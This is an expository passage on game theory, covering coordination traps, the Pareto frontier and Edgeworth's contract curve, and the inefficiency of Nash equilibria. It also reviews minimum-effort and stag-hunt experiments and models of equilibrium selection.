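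Long working hours can be either kind of trap. Suppose two colleagues compete for a promotion that each values as much as 16 hours of free time, and each one's chance of getting it equals their share of the total overtime. In equilibrium, each works 4 hours of overtime for a half chance of promotion, a payoff of 8 − 4 = 4. If each worked one hour, their chances would be the same and each would get 7. But a colleague who expects the other to work one hour does best to work three, which gives a three-quarters chance and a payoff of 12 − 3 = 9. Four hours each is the only equilibrium, so an agreement to work less would not hold.

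Now suppose there is no promotion, but the boss thinks badly of whoever leaves first. Each worker loses 2 by staying two hours late and 3 by leaving before the other. If both leave on time, neither loses anything, and neither has a reason to stay. If both stay, each loses 2, and neither wants to leave first. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the workers may be stuck in the worse one only because each expects the other to stay.

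Envy may not explain long hours. In *Games of Love and Hate*, Ray and Vohra study games in which other people affect a player only through how well off they are. Under some restrictions on how players' feelings about each other interact, they prove that every equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, even if people resent each other's good fortune. Long hours that leave everyone worse off must therefore involve some other link between people, such as competition for a limited number of promotions or a comparison of incomes rather than happiness.

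An arms race has a better equilibrium, mutual restraint, if a state gets less from escalating alone, as in the escalation game, where it gets 3 instead of 4. States then arm because they fear the other will. If escalating alone brought 5, because the state could then take territory or dictate terms, escalating would be best whatever the other state did. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance would not help.

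If mutual escalation is also so dangerous that a threatened state would rather give way, the game becomes one that Heller and Winter classify as hawk-dove, in which efforts are substitutes. With payoffs of 5 for escalating alone and −1 each for mutual escalation, one state escalates and the other backs down. This outcome is unfair but efficient, because the state that escalated would be worse off under mutual restraint. Rival governments may not know which of these games they are in, because each has to guess how much the other values superiority.

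### Can more competition help the competitors?

In the shared-resource game, a third player cuts the payoff of the first two from 16 to 9. Sekeris and Siqueira (2020), in *Payoff-Improving Competition*, show that when efforts are complements, a new competitor can instead create an equilibrium with lower total effort, which leaves all the players better off. They apply this to rival producers, common resources and contests whose prize depends on the players' efforts, and note that existing firms might gain from subsidizing a newcomer.

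In the paper's main example, each unit of effort earns E^(−α) + E^(−α/2), where E is total effort. If α is 3.5, two players have an equilibrium with a total effort of 2.78 and a payoff of 0.27 each. With a third identical player, total effort in equilibrium falls to 0.59 and each player's payoff rises to 1.73.

The result depends on very steep responses, with the slope of the reaction curve above one at both of these equilibria, as it was at the traders' tipping point of 2. A newcomer shifts the curve up, which moves its crossing with the diagonal to a lower effort because the curve crosses from below. The new equilibrium is better, but if the two original players started at their old efforts and all three kept responding to what the others last did, they would raise their efforts and move further away from it.

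## The Pareto frontier and the contract surface

Alfredo and Bob do best as a pair if they put in 6 units of effort between them, but they need not put in 3 each. If Alfredo puts in 2 and Bob 4, they earn 12 and 24, and no other pair of efforts gives one of them more without giving the other less. The Pareto frontier is the set of all payoff combinations with this property. The contract surface is the set of efforts that produce them, and for two players it is usually a curve.

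### Edgeworth's contract curve

The idea is older than game theory. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) imagined two people whose interests depend on two quantities that neither may change without the other's consent. In his example, Robinson Crusoe and Friday bargain over how much Friday works and how much Crusoe pays him. Edgeworth asked which contracts they would not both agree to change.

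Put one quantity on each axis of a graph, so that every point is a possible contract. An indifference curve joins all the contracts that one person likes equally well, and each person has one such curve through every point. Where Crusoe's curve crosses Friday's, there is a wedge between the two in which both are better off, so both will agree to a small step into it. There is no wedge where the curves only touch and the two people want to move in opposite directions. These points form the contract curve. If the payoffs are u₁ and u₂ and the quantities x and y, every point on it satisfies

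(∂u₁/∂x)(∂u₂/∂y) − (∂u₁/∂y)(∂u₂/∂x) = 0.

Edgeworth noted that the equation is necessary but not sufficient, because the curves can also touch where both people want to move the same way. He illustrated this with two overlapping spheres, whose heights above the page represent the two payoffs. The equation holds all along the line through their centres. But beyond both centres, both people gain by moving back along the line towards the nearer centre. One person's gain means the other's loss only between the centres.

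Neither Friday nor Crusoe will accept a contract that he likes less than no contract, so they can only settle on the part of the curve between their indifference curves through the no-contract point. Their interests are directly opposed along this part, and Edgeworth concluded that the contract alone doesn't determine where they end up.

### More than two players

Smale (1975), in *Global Analysis and Economics*, studied the points from which no small move raises everyone's payoff, for any number of people. Suppose n players choose efforts e₁ to eₙ, and each could do a little more or a little less. If no small joint change helps them all, there are weights λ₁ to λₙ, none negative and not all zero, such that

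Σⱼ λⱼ ∂uⱼ/∂eᵢ = 0 for every i.

If we multiply each player's payoff by its weight, the gains and losses from a small increase in any one player's effort cancel out.

The derivatives ∂uⱼ/∂eᵢ form a square matrix, with a row for each player's effort and a column for each player's payoff. The condition means that some weighted sum of the columns is zero, so the determinant is zero. With two players, this is Edgeworth's equation. The solutions to a single equation in n efforts normally form a surface of n − 1 dimensions, which is a curve for two players and a two-dimensional sheet for three. Smale also reports a result by Truman Bewley for economies in which consumers exchange goods. Under standard assumptions about tastes, the set of efficient allocations can be stretched or bent into a line segment for two consumers, a triangle for three, and so on.

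Some inefficient points also satisfy Smale's condition. A group can be at a point where no small change helps everybody but a large one would. So a group that agrees only to small improvements can stop short of the frontier.

### The fishers' contract curve

In the shared-resource game, one more unit of effort changes the payoffs at these rates:

| | Alfredo's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
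| More effort by Alfredo | 12 − S − e₁ | −e₂ |
| More effort by Bob | −e₁ | 12 − S − e₂ |

The determinant is

(12 − S − e₁)(12 − S − e₂) − e₁e₂ = (12 − S)² − (12 − S)S = (12 − S)(12 − 2S).

It is zero if total effort S is 6 or 12. At 12, a unit of effort earns nothing, so both payoffs are zero. Both rows of the table are then −e₁ and −e₂. A weighted sum of two negative numbers can be zero only if one of the weights is negative, so the condition fails. At 6, the top row is e₂ and −e₂, which cancel if the weights are equal. The contract curve is therefore S = 6.

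The same answer follows without calculus. Together the fishers earn S(12 − S), and each gets a share equal to his share of the effort. If total effort S is anything other than 6, they can move it to 6 while keeping their shares the same, and both will gain. Total earnings on the curve are always 36, so the frontier is the straight line u₁ + u₂ = 36.

On a graph with Alfredo's effort on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis, the contract curve is a straight line from 6 on one axis to 6 on the other. The equilibrium at (4, 4) lies above it. Alfredo's indifference curve through the equilibrium is an arch with its top at that point, because 4 is his best response when Bob chooses 4. He prefers every point under the arch to the equilibrium. Bob's indifference curve is the same arch turned on its side. The two arches enclose a lens that stretches from (4, 4) down to (2, 2), where each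 fisher earns 16, the same as at the equilibrium. Both prefer any point inside the lens to the equilibrium. The contract curve passes through the lens where each effort is between 8/3 and 10/3, and there each fisher earns between 16 and 20.

The condition can also be understood as an exchange of favours. Suppose both fishers are at an effort of 3.5. If Alfredo cuts his effort slightly, he loses 1.5 per unit of effort cut and Bob gains 3.5, so if both cut back, each gains 2 per unit. At 3 each, the one who cuts back loses 3 per unit and the other gains 3, so neither gains if both cut back further.

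With three fishers, the determinant is (12 − S)²(12 − 2S), and the contract surface is the part of the plane S = 6 where no effort is negative. This is a triangle, and at each corner one fisher does all the fishing. The equilibrium gives each of them a payoff of 9, so all three do at least as well at the points where each puts in at least 1.5 units of effort. Those points form a smaller triangle in the middle, with a sixteenth of the area.

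At the centre of the triangle, where each fisher puts in 2, a cut by one of the others gives a fisher half of what they lose by making an equal cut themselves, so equal cuts by both others exactly offset that loss. For unequal players, the test uses a matrix whose entries show how much each player gains from another's contribution (here, a cut), relative to what they lose by contributing the same amount. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (Golub, 2025) explains the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which applies here. If the entries are non-negative and link all the players, directly or indirectly, only the largest eigenvalue has a set of positive weights, and these are unique up to scale. Efficiency requires this eigenvalue to be exactly 1. When the three fishers put in 2 each, it is ½ + ½ = 1. At 2.5 each it is 2.5, so they could still gain by all cutting back.

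A rule of conduct can also lead to the surface. Suppose each fisher asks what would happen if everyone changed their effort in the same proportion, rather than what would happen if they alone fished more. If total effort is 6, neither wants such a change, however the 6 units are divided. The economist John Roemer calls such an outcome a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, after Kant's principle of acting as you would wish others to act. In other games, the rule selects only some of the efficient outcomes. For games where the spillovers all have the same sign, Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, prove that players can reach any efficient outcome in which everyone makes some effort if they apply the rule only to effort above suitably chosen minimum levels. The players still have to agree on the minimums, which decide who gets what, and follow the rule,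 although at 3 units each either fisher would gain by ignoring it.

### Why equilibria usually miss the surface

In an equilibrium where every player could do a little more or less, ∂uᵢ/∂eᵢ = 0 for each player i, so the diagonal of the matrix is zero, but the other entries need not be. For the fishers at 4 each, the rows are (0, −4) and (−4, 0), and a weighted sum of them with non-negative weights is zero only if both weights are zero.

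The same happens with any number of players if all the spillovers have the same sign. Each row then has one zero and n − 1 numbers of the same sign, so its weighted sum can be zero only if the weights on all the other players are zero. Since this holds for every row, no player can have a positive weight. If some spillovers are positive and others negative, the sums could cancel, but only by coincidence, because the n equilibrium conditions already determine the n efforts and efficiency adds another equation that they would have to satisfy.

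Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, turned this counting argument into a theorem. If payoffs have continuous second derivatives, then for almost all games, the number of equilibria is finite and at least one player is at a vertex of their strategy set at any efficient equilibrium. If a player chooses an effort between a minimum and a maximum, the vertices are those two limits. "Almost all" means that an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can turn any exception into a game that satisfies both conclusions, and a game that satisfies them still does after any small enough change.

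Dubey illustrates the theorem with two players who jointly pick a point in a unit square. The first chooses the horizontal coordinate and the second chooses the vertical one. Each has a favourite point, and their loss is the square of its distance from the chosen point. Suppose the first player's favourite is (0.2, 0.4) and the second's is (0.8, 0.6). Each does best by choosing their own favourite's coordinate, so the equilibrium is (0.2, 0.6), with losses of 0.04 and 0.36. The efficient points lie on the straight line between the two favourites, as they do between the centres of Edgeworth's spheres. Moving to the nearest efficient point, (0.26, 0.42), would reduce their losses to 0.004 and 0.324.

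The equilibrium would be efficient if the favourites had the same horizontal or the same vertical coordinate, but the slightest shift in either one would make it inefficient. An equilibrium where a player's choice is at the end of its range can stay efficient after small shifts. If the favourites are (−0.5, 0.4) and (−0.2, 0.6), both to the left of the square, the first player goes as far left as possible, to 0, and the second chooses 0.6. No other point in the square is as good for the second player, so any change that would help the first player would hurt the second. This remains true after small shifts in the favourites.

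Mutual restraint in the escalation game is also an efficient equilibrium at a vertex, but an equilibrium at a vertex can be inefficient, as mutual escalation is. If players can randomize, the vertices are the outcomes in which every player makes a definite choice. The equilibrium of the report game in which both authors toss a coin is therefore not at a vertex. Such equilibria are almost never efficient, and this one gives each author 1 instead of 2.

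Dubey's theorem sets a stricter condition for strong equilibria, in which no group of players can change their strategies together so that some of them gain and none lose. In almost all smooth games, at most one player in a strong equilibrium is not at a vertex.

### Kinks, love and hate

The theorem doesn't apply to the minimum-effort game because the game's payoffs aren't smooth. Each player's payoff has a kink where all efforts are equal, so any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. A smooth game would almost always have a finite number of equilibria. In Bryant's version, the best equilibrium is efficient even though every player could choose a higher or lower effort.

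This depends on the kink being exact. Suppose a group of three has a = 0.20 and b = 0.10, and the minimum is replaced with a smooth formula that stays very close to it and treats the members alike. If all three start at the same effort and each adds one unit, the result rises by one unit, and each member contributes a third of that rise. One more unit of effort then brings a member 0.20/3, or about 0.067, but costs 0.10. Everyone would rather do slightly less than the others, so the only equilibrium left is the lowest effort.

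Ray and Vohra found the other escape, in which players affect each other only through how well off they are. Suppose Ada works e hours on her own project, which is worth 6e − e² to her, and her payoff is this amount plus half of Ben's payoff. Ben is in the same position. Each works 3 hours, making each project worth 9, and each gets 18, since 9 + 18/2 = 18. If they resent each other and subtract half of the other's payoff instead, they still work 3 hours and each gets 6.

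Both outcomes are efficient. Ada's hours affect Ben only through her payoff, which peaks at 3 hours, so a small change in her hours from there has no first-order effect on either of them. Every entry in the matrix is therefore zero, including those off the diagonal, and any weights satisfy the condition for efficiency. This argument covers only small changes, but Ray and Vohra's proof also covers large ones and doesn't require smooth payoffs.

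They do require that any given actions determine exactly one set of payoffs, and that the feedback between players' payoffs not grow without limit. Both conditions must still hold if some players' payoffs are fixed, and each payoff must depend continuously on the others'.

The report game shows what goes wrong otherwise. If Ada works two weeks, she gets 0 when Ben's payoff is 1 and 2 when his payoff is 2. We could describe her as someone who cares only about Ben's payoff. Hers would be 0 if his is 1 or less, and would rise to 2 as his rises from 1 to 2. But if Ben is like this too and both work two weeks, payoffs of 0 each are as consistent as payoffs of 2 each, because a payoff of 0 for either one gives the other 0. Ray and Vohra prove that any game with an inefficient equilibrium breaks at least one of their assumptions when rewritten in this form.

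Their theorem also implies that if no one's payoff falls when the others' payoffs rise, the frontier is a single point that is best for everyone. If people resent each other's success, the frontier has the usual range of trade-offs.

### When players can pay each other

If payoffs are in money and the players can transfer it, an outcome is efficient only if the total payoff is as high as possible, because the players could share a larger total so that everyone is better off. The weights in Smale's condition must then all be equal. For Alfredo and Bob they already are, so even without payments the two fishers can reach any split of 36 in which both earn something.

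This changes if the fishers have different costs. If each unit of effort costs Bob 2 more than it costs Alfredo, Bob earns e₂(10 − S). Without payments, the contract curve runs from 6 units by Alfredo alone to 5 by Bob alone, and the total payoff along it falls from 36 to 25. With payments, the only efficient pair of efforts is 6 by Alfredo and 0 by Bob, and Alfredo pays Bob to stay ashore.

In equilibrium, Alfredo earns 21.8 and Bob 7.1. If Alfredo gets at least 21.8, Bob can get at most about 9.7 without payments and 14.2 with them. Payments make more divisions possible, but fewer combinations of effort remain efficient.

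The prisoner's dilemma version of the report game changes in the same way. If Ada works and Ben slacks, Ben gets 3 and Ada gets 0, which is efficient without payments. With payments, both could do better if they both worked for 2 each and Ada paid Ben 1.5, leaving him with 3.5 and her with 0.5. In the escalation game, the frontier without payments is the single point (4, 4). With payments, it is every division of 8, all of which require mutual restraint.

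### Two gaps

A group at a bad equilibrium may be missing two separate gains. The gap between equilibria is what everyone would gain by moving from the worst equilibrium to the best. The gap to the frontier is what they would then gain by moving from the best equilibrium to an efficient outcome. This table shows each player's payoff when all make the same effort.

| Game | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | Best outcome with equal efforts | Gap between equilibria | Gap to the frontier |
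|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report game | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum-effort game, efforts 1 to 7 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Escalation game | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Traders | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10.56 | 4 | 6.06 |
| Report game as a prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Two fishers | 16 | 16 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Four fishers | 5.76 | 5.76 | 9 | 0 | 3.24 |

The traders have both gaps, but complementary efforts with positive spillovers don't always leave a gap to the frontier. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) proves that in one such game, where participants exchange data, no outcome dominates the highest equilibrium.

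Computer scientists usually measure these losses as ratios. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, define the price of anarchy as the ratio of the worst equilibrium to the best possible outcome, and the price of stability as the ratio of the best equilibrium to the best possible outcome. Both ratios usually compare total payoffs or costs. In one of their examples, players split the cost of a network link equally. If ten players can use a link that costs 10 or one that costs 1.01, everyone using the expensive link is an equilibrium, because each pays 1 and would pay 1.01 by switching alone. The price of anarchy is about 10, but the price of stability is 1, since everyone using the cheap link is also an equilibrium.

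Ratios make sense only if zero is meaningful, as it is for money or travel time. In the minimum-effort game, the worst equilibrium pays 54 percent as much as the best. Without the constant of 0.60, which affects nobody's choices, it would pay 14 percent as much. The constant doesn't affect the gaps in the table.

A group with only one equilibrium can still be very far from the frontier. Golub studies players linked in a network, each of whom gains from working alongside the others. For two equal players, let the payoff be

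beᵢ + meᵢeⱼ − eᵢ²/2,

where b is what a player's effort brings in by itself and m is the strength of the link. The slope of the reaction curve is m, so if m is below one there is a single equilibrium, in which each player's effort is b/(1 − m). If m is below one half, the two would do best at b/(1 − 2m) each, and the best total payoff is (1 − m)²/(1 − 2m) times the equilibrium total. That is 1.125 times if m is 0.25, 1.8 times if it is 0.4 and 13 times if it is 0.49. Golub proves that the same formula gives the largest possible loss in bigger networks with symmetric links and equal costs, with the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links in place of m.

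## Why groups settle on low effort and stay there

In the minimum-effort game, a group at the best equilibrium cannot do better, and no member gains by changing their effort. But reaching that equilibrium is harder than staying there. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), undergraduates at Texas A&M University played the game for money, and the large groups ended up at or near the worst equilibrium.

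### Fifteen students and one number

In each of ten rounds, students in groups of 14 to 16 chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. The experimenters then announced the lowest effort anyone in the group had chosen. As in the earlier table, each student earned $0.60 plus $0.20 times the group's lowest effort, minus $0.10 times their own effort. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that a student could earn from $5.74 to $35.30 in a typical two-hour session.

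The students started out fairly hopeful. In the first round, 31 percent chose 7 and only 2 percent chose 1 (Crawford 1997, *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*). By the tenth round, 72 percent chose 1, and it was the most common choice in every group.

The experimenters then ruled out the possibility that the students hadn't understood the game. They made effort free, so that choosing 7 could never cost anyone money. In the first round 84 percent chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 percent did. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84 percent of the same students were choosing 1 within five rounds.

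In the last part of the experiment, the students played in pairs, with the same payoffs as before.

| Version of the game | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 students, costly effort | 31% choose 7, 2% choose 1 | 72% at 1 by round 10 |
| The same groups, free effort | 84% choose 7 | 96% at 7 by round 5 |
| The same groups, costly effort again | | 84% at 1 by round 5 |
| Pairs who stay together | | 90% at 7 by round 7 |
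| Pairs who change every round | 37% choose 7 | No clear trend |

Devetag and Ortmann report that other researchers have since found the same collapse in groups of 6 to 14. Telling the students everyone's choice instead of just the lowest seems to have made little difference.

### One doubtful member is enough

Suppose a student is choosing between 1 and 7. Choosing 1 earns 0.70 for certain. Choosing 7 earns 1.30 if all the others also choose 7, but 0.10 if even one of them chooses 1. The two choices have the same expected payoff if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is one half. If each of the others independently chooses 7 with probability q and otherwise chooses 1, that chance is qⁿ⁻¹ in a group of n, so 7 is worth choosing only if qⁿ⁻¹ ≥ ½.

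| Group size | Confidence in each other member needed to choose 7 | Expected payoff from 7 if that confidence is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.18 |
| 3 | 71% | 1.07 |
| 6 | 87% | 0.81 |
| 15 | 95% | 0.37 |

In a group of fifteen, a student who is 90 percent sure that each of the others will choose high effort should still choose 1, which pays 0.70. More generally, high effort in the minimum-effort game pays at least as much as low effort on average when qⁿ⁻¹ ≥ b/a, where q is the chance that each other player chooses high effort, n is the group size, a is the return on each unit of the group's minimum effort, and b is the cost of each unit of a player's own effort.

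Students could also choose something in between. One more unit of effort costs 0.10 and brings 0.20 if everyone else is already higher, so a student should keep adding units as long as there is at least a one-half chance that everyone else is higher. Suppose a student thinks that every effort from 1 to 7 is equally likely for each of the others. In a pair, the chance that the partner chooses at least 4 is 4/7 and the chance of at least 5 is 3/7, so the student should choose 4. In a group of fifteen, the chance that all the others choose at least 2 is only (6/7)¹⁴, or about 12 percent, so a student with the same beliefs about each person should choose 1.

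Knez and Camerer found that coordination got steadily worse as groups grew, with the biggest drop between two players and three. Di Girolamo (2015) also found that groups of three coordinated more easily than groups of six.

But size alone doesn't explain why the fixed pairs succeeded, since the changing pairs were just as small. A student who keeps the same partner can lose some money by choosing 7 now and earn it back later if the partner follows. With a new partner every round, someone else gets the benefit. Devetag and Ortmann describe a two-person stag hunt experiment by Clark and Sefton. In the first round, before anyone had learned anything about their partner, 60 percent of those who would keep their partner took the risky option, compared with 30 percent of those who would not.

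Members of a large group can't easily teach one another this way. If everyone is at 1, a student who goes up to 7 loses 0.60 per round compared with staying at 1 until all fourteen others have followed, and then gains 0.60 per round. With ten rounds left, the student comes out ahead only if all fourteen follow within four rounds.

### When the middle choice counts instead

The first round can also determine the outcome of later rounds. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, had groups of nine play for several rounds with the same seven effort levels, but this time payoffs depended on the median, the middle of the nine efforts when ranked. In the main version, a student earned 0.10 times the median, minus 0.05 times the square of their distance from it, plus 0.60. Each student again does best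 by matching the group, and earns 1.30 if everyone chooses 7 but 0.70 if everyone chooses 1.

Only 15 percent of students in this version chose 7 in the first round, and none of the six groups that played it ended at 7. But the groups didn't drop to the lowest choice either. Goeree and Holt note that in all twelve sessions, including those with other payoffs, the median choice stayed where it was in the first round.

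When all nine members of a group choose an effort of 4 in the median-effort game, each earns 1.00. A member who switches to 7 or 1 earns only 0.55 and leaves the median at 4, so the others have no reason to react. Five members would have to move together to change the median. In the minimum-effort game, by contrast, a single member who drops to 1 makes 1 the best choice for everyone.

Crawford compares the two games to faculty meetings. Suppose a meeting can start only when everyone has arrived, and nobody likes to wait. Each member tries to arrive at the same time as the last of the others, and since someone is always a little late, people come later and later. If the meeting can start once half the members have arrived, one late person doesn't delay it, and the starting time holds steady.

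The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the experimenters changed more than one thing. Devetag and Ortmann point out that being far from the median cost students much more than being far from the minimum and could even lose them money, which may have affected first-round choices and held the groups in place. Goeree and Holt later ran a median game for three players in which each paid a constant cost per unit of effort. Effort rose when the cost was low, fell when it was high, and stayed roughly level only when it was in between. So the first round does not always decide the outcome, even when payoffs depend on the median.

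### How a group learns its way down

Crawford's 1997 paper explains both results with one model of learning, which he had published two years earlier. Each player starts with some guess about the group. After each round, the player moves part of the way from their own last effort towards the announced number:

xₜ = βyₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)xₜ₋₁ + ζₜ.

Here x is the player's effort, y is the announced minimum or median, β is the share of the distance from x to y that the player covers, and ζ is a random deviation that differs between players because they draw different conclusions from the same announcement. The deviations shrink as players get better at predicting one another.

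Without these deviations, the minimum would never fall. If the lowest effort is 4, players above 4 come down towards it but not past it, and the player at 4 stays. In the experiment, players above the minimum moved only part of the way down on average. Yet the minimum fell in 9 of the 13 cases in which it still could, because somebody went below it, as someone in a group of fifteen usually does. The announced minimum falls when one player goes below it but doesn't rise when others try a higher effort, whereas in a median, upward and downward deviations cancel on average.

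Crawford shows that the average effort at which a group ends up is roughly

α + μβS,

where α is the average first-round effort and S adds up, over all rounds, how widely the players' efforts would be spread. The number μ is what the announced statistic picks out on average from a set of draws from a standard bell curve. For the median it is 0, and for the lowest of fifteen it is −1.74. In the large groups, Crawford estimated α as 5.45 and β as 0.25, and judged that S was very unlikely to be less than 10. The predicted final effort is then at most 5.45 − 1.74 × 0.25 × 10 = 1.10. For the main version of the median game, it is simply the starting value of 4.75.

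Crawford fitted these numbers to the same data that they explain, so their success is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Still, the mechanism explains how a group can start above 5 and end near 1 even though payoffs never change and nobody wants that result. According to the estimates, the first-round median accounts for only 46 percent of the variation in final medians in the main version, so the finding that the median never moved in twelve sessions was partly luck.

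A group may also stay at a bad outcome for reasons unrelated to its history. Al-Ubaydli points out that cautious people would choose low effort in the first round and in every later round. Anyone looking only at the results would think the early rounds had trapped the group.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Game theorists have also tried to work out from the payoffs alone which equilibrium players will choose. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed payoff dominance and risk dominance as principles for doing this. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for everyone than any other equilibrium. One equilibrium risk-dominates another if players would choose it under a wider range of beliefs about what the others will do. When the two principles conflict, Harsanyi and Selten give priority to payoff dominance.

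In the escalation game, a state restrains only if it is at least two thirds sure that the other state will, so the beliefs that support restraint cover a third of the range from 0 to 1. This fraction is called the basin of attraction of restraint, and restraint is risk dominant only if it is more than a half.

Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance describes the large groups of students throughout. Payoff dominance predicts an effort of 7, which 31 percent chose in the first round, and risk dominance predicts 1, which 2 percent chose. If students had chosen at random, 14 percent would have picked each. Ten rounds later, most students chose 1. The principles might describe different stages, with people drawn to the best outcome at first and then pushed towards the safe one, but Harsanyi and Selten meant their theory for players who can work out the answer before they start.

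There is much more evidence on games with two players and two choices. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier stag-hunt experiments with 970 participants. People hunted the stag more often when its basin of attraction was larger, and this relationship strengthened with experience. Even so, in games where hunting hares was risk-dominant, the share of people who hunted the stag in the eighth round ranged from 0 to 90 percent.

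They also ran a new experiment in which students played sixteen stag hunts at once, with a new partner in each of fifteen rounds. In one game, the basin of the better choice was a third, as in the escalation game. The share of students choosing it fell from 44 percent in the first round to 10 percent in the last, as risk dominance predicts. In another game, the better choice was risk-dominant, with a basin of 0.57, but one session ended with more than 90 percent of students choosing it and another with fewer than 20 percent.

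Whether students played one game or several also mattered. In a game with a basin of 0.38, only 20 percent of students made the better choice by the end when they played it as one of sixteen games. When other students played only that game, most came to make the better choice. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good outcome, though the size of the basin helps predict how likely one is.

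An experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio, described by Devetag and Ortmann, is stronger evidence against the idea that groups settle on the risk-dominant choice. Groups of eight played 75 stag hunts in changing pairs, and the payoff of the safe choice changed each time. When the safe choice was risk-dominant, 65 percent still took the risky choice, which pays more if both players make it, in the first ten rounds, and about 90 percent did in the last ten. The changing payoffs meant that players could not simply copy the previous round, and they seem to have settled on the rule of going for the better outcome.

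The conflict between the two principles can disappear when there is no safe choice. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (Dong and Zhang, 2026) studies games in which everyone gets nothing unless all make the same choice. Its procedure starts with players who choose at random and gradually gives the payoffs more weight. If one outcome is better for everyone than all the others, the procedure always leads to it.

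### What a mistake costs

Goeree and Holt's two versions of the minimum-effort game have the same equilibria, but the cost of effort, c, changes how much a player loses by guessing wrong. Each player earns 1 for every unit of the group's lowest effort and pays c for every unit of their own. A player who chooses one unit more than the others therefore loses c, and a player who chooses one unit less loses 1 − c. When c is a quarter, choosing too high loses less than choosing too low, and when c is three quarters, the reverse is true.

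Goeree and Holt tested this with pairs of students at the University of Virginia who changed partners in each of ten rounds. Efforts could be any number from 110 to 170, so there was no obvious round number to settle on. They ran three ten-student sessions at each cost of effort. First-round choices were similar at both costs, averaging near the middle of the range, but they had clearly diverged by the fifth round. In the last three rounds, average effort was 159 with the low cost and 126 with the high one, and every low-cost session had a higher average than every high-cost session.

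Goeree and Holt explain this difference with a potential function, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley had studied in general form. This is a single function that goes up or down by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever player changes their choice. For the minimum-effort game, it is

V = a·min(e₁, …, eₙ) − b(e₁ + … + eₙ).

If one player changes effort, V changes by the same amount as that player's payoff, because the first term and the player's own cost change as they do in the payoff and the others' costs stay the same. When everyone chooses the same effort e, V is (a − nb)e, so it is highest at the top effort if nb < a and at the bottom effort if nb > a.

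This condition is much stricter than a > b, which is all an equilibrium needs. In the Texas experiment, nb was 1.50 for fifteen students, while a was 0.20. For pairs, nb was exactly 0.20, so the potential favours no effort level over any other, and the changing pairs did drift without a clear direction. The condition may also explain why Knez and Camerer saw the biggest drop between two players and three, since with the costs they used, two players are exactly on the dividing line and three are past it.

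If that is right, three players should do well when the cost of effort is low enough. Goeree and Holt ran two sessions with groups of three, one with an effort cost of 0.1 and the other with 0.5. Effort started at the same level in both, then rose to the maximum in the low-cost session and fell in the high-cost one.

Real choices are noisier than this, and Anderson, Goeree and Holt had already added random error to the theory. Players tend towards the choices that pay more, but they make mistakes, and more often when a mistake loses them little. Goeree and Holt estimated the amount of error from the pairs, which gave predicted averages of 154 for the low cost and 126 for the high one, close to the actual 159 and 126. The same amount of error also gave a close prediction for the groups of three with the high cost. But it predicted an average of 154 for the groups of three with the low cost,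 which had all gone to 170 and stayed there. It also failed to predict one high-cost session of pairs that started low and fell to 112. In both cases, earlier choices in the group affected later ones, and the theory leaves that out.

### Small doubts about the payoffs

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme reached a similar dividing line in 1993 by a different route, now known as global games. Suppose the students can choose only 7 or 1, and nobody knows exactly what the safe choice pays. Each student gets a private estimate of it with a small error. A student whose estimate is above 1.30 will choose 1 whatever the others do. A student whose estimate is just below 1.30 knows that some of the others probably have estimates above 1.30, and so chooses 1 as well. Students with slightly lower estimates expect this and also choose 1, and so on down to some cutoff. Students with very low estimates choose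 7, and the same reasoning works upwards from there to the same cutoff.

If a student's estimate is exactly at the cutoff, it is equally likely to have any rank in the group. The others all choose 7 only if this student's estimate is the highest, which has probability 1/n. Choosing 7 is therefore worth 0.10 + 1.20/n, which is 0.70 for a pair and 0.18 for a group of fifteen. Since the safe choice actually pays 0.70, fifteen students should all choose it, however small the errors in their estimates are. For the pair, the two choices are again worth exactly the same.

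The result is right for the large groups, but Crawford doubts that it explains them, because people in experiments rarely reason through nearly that many steps. The size of the errors is also a problem. If they are large, group size has a gradual effect, as it did in the laboratory, but some students should also keep choosing 7 while others choose 1. The real groups mostly settled on a single effort level.

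### Attitudes to risk

All these calculations assume that players care only about their average payoff. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, drop this assumption. They value an uncertain payoff R at (1/β)·log E[e^(βR)], where β is now a measure of taste for risk. If β is positive, the player likes risk and gives extra weight to good results. If β is negative, bad results count for more, and at zero only the average matters. For the escalation game, their formula for the confidence a state needs before it restrains becomes

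(e^(2β) − 1) / [(e^(4β) − e^(3β)) + (e^(2β) − 1)].

| β | Value placed on an even chance of 4 or 0 | Confidence needed to restrain |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.1 | 88% |
| 0 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.28 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 37% |

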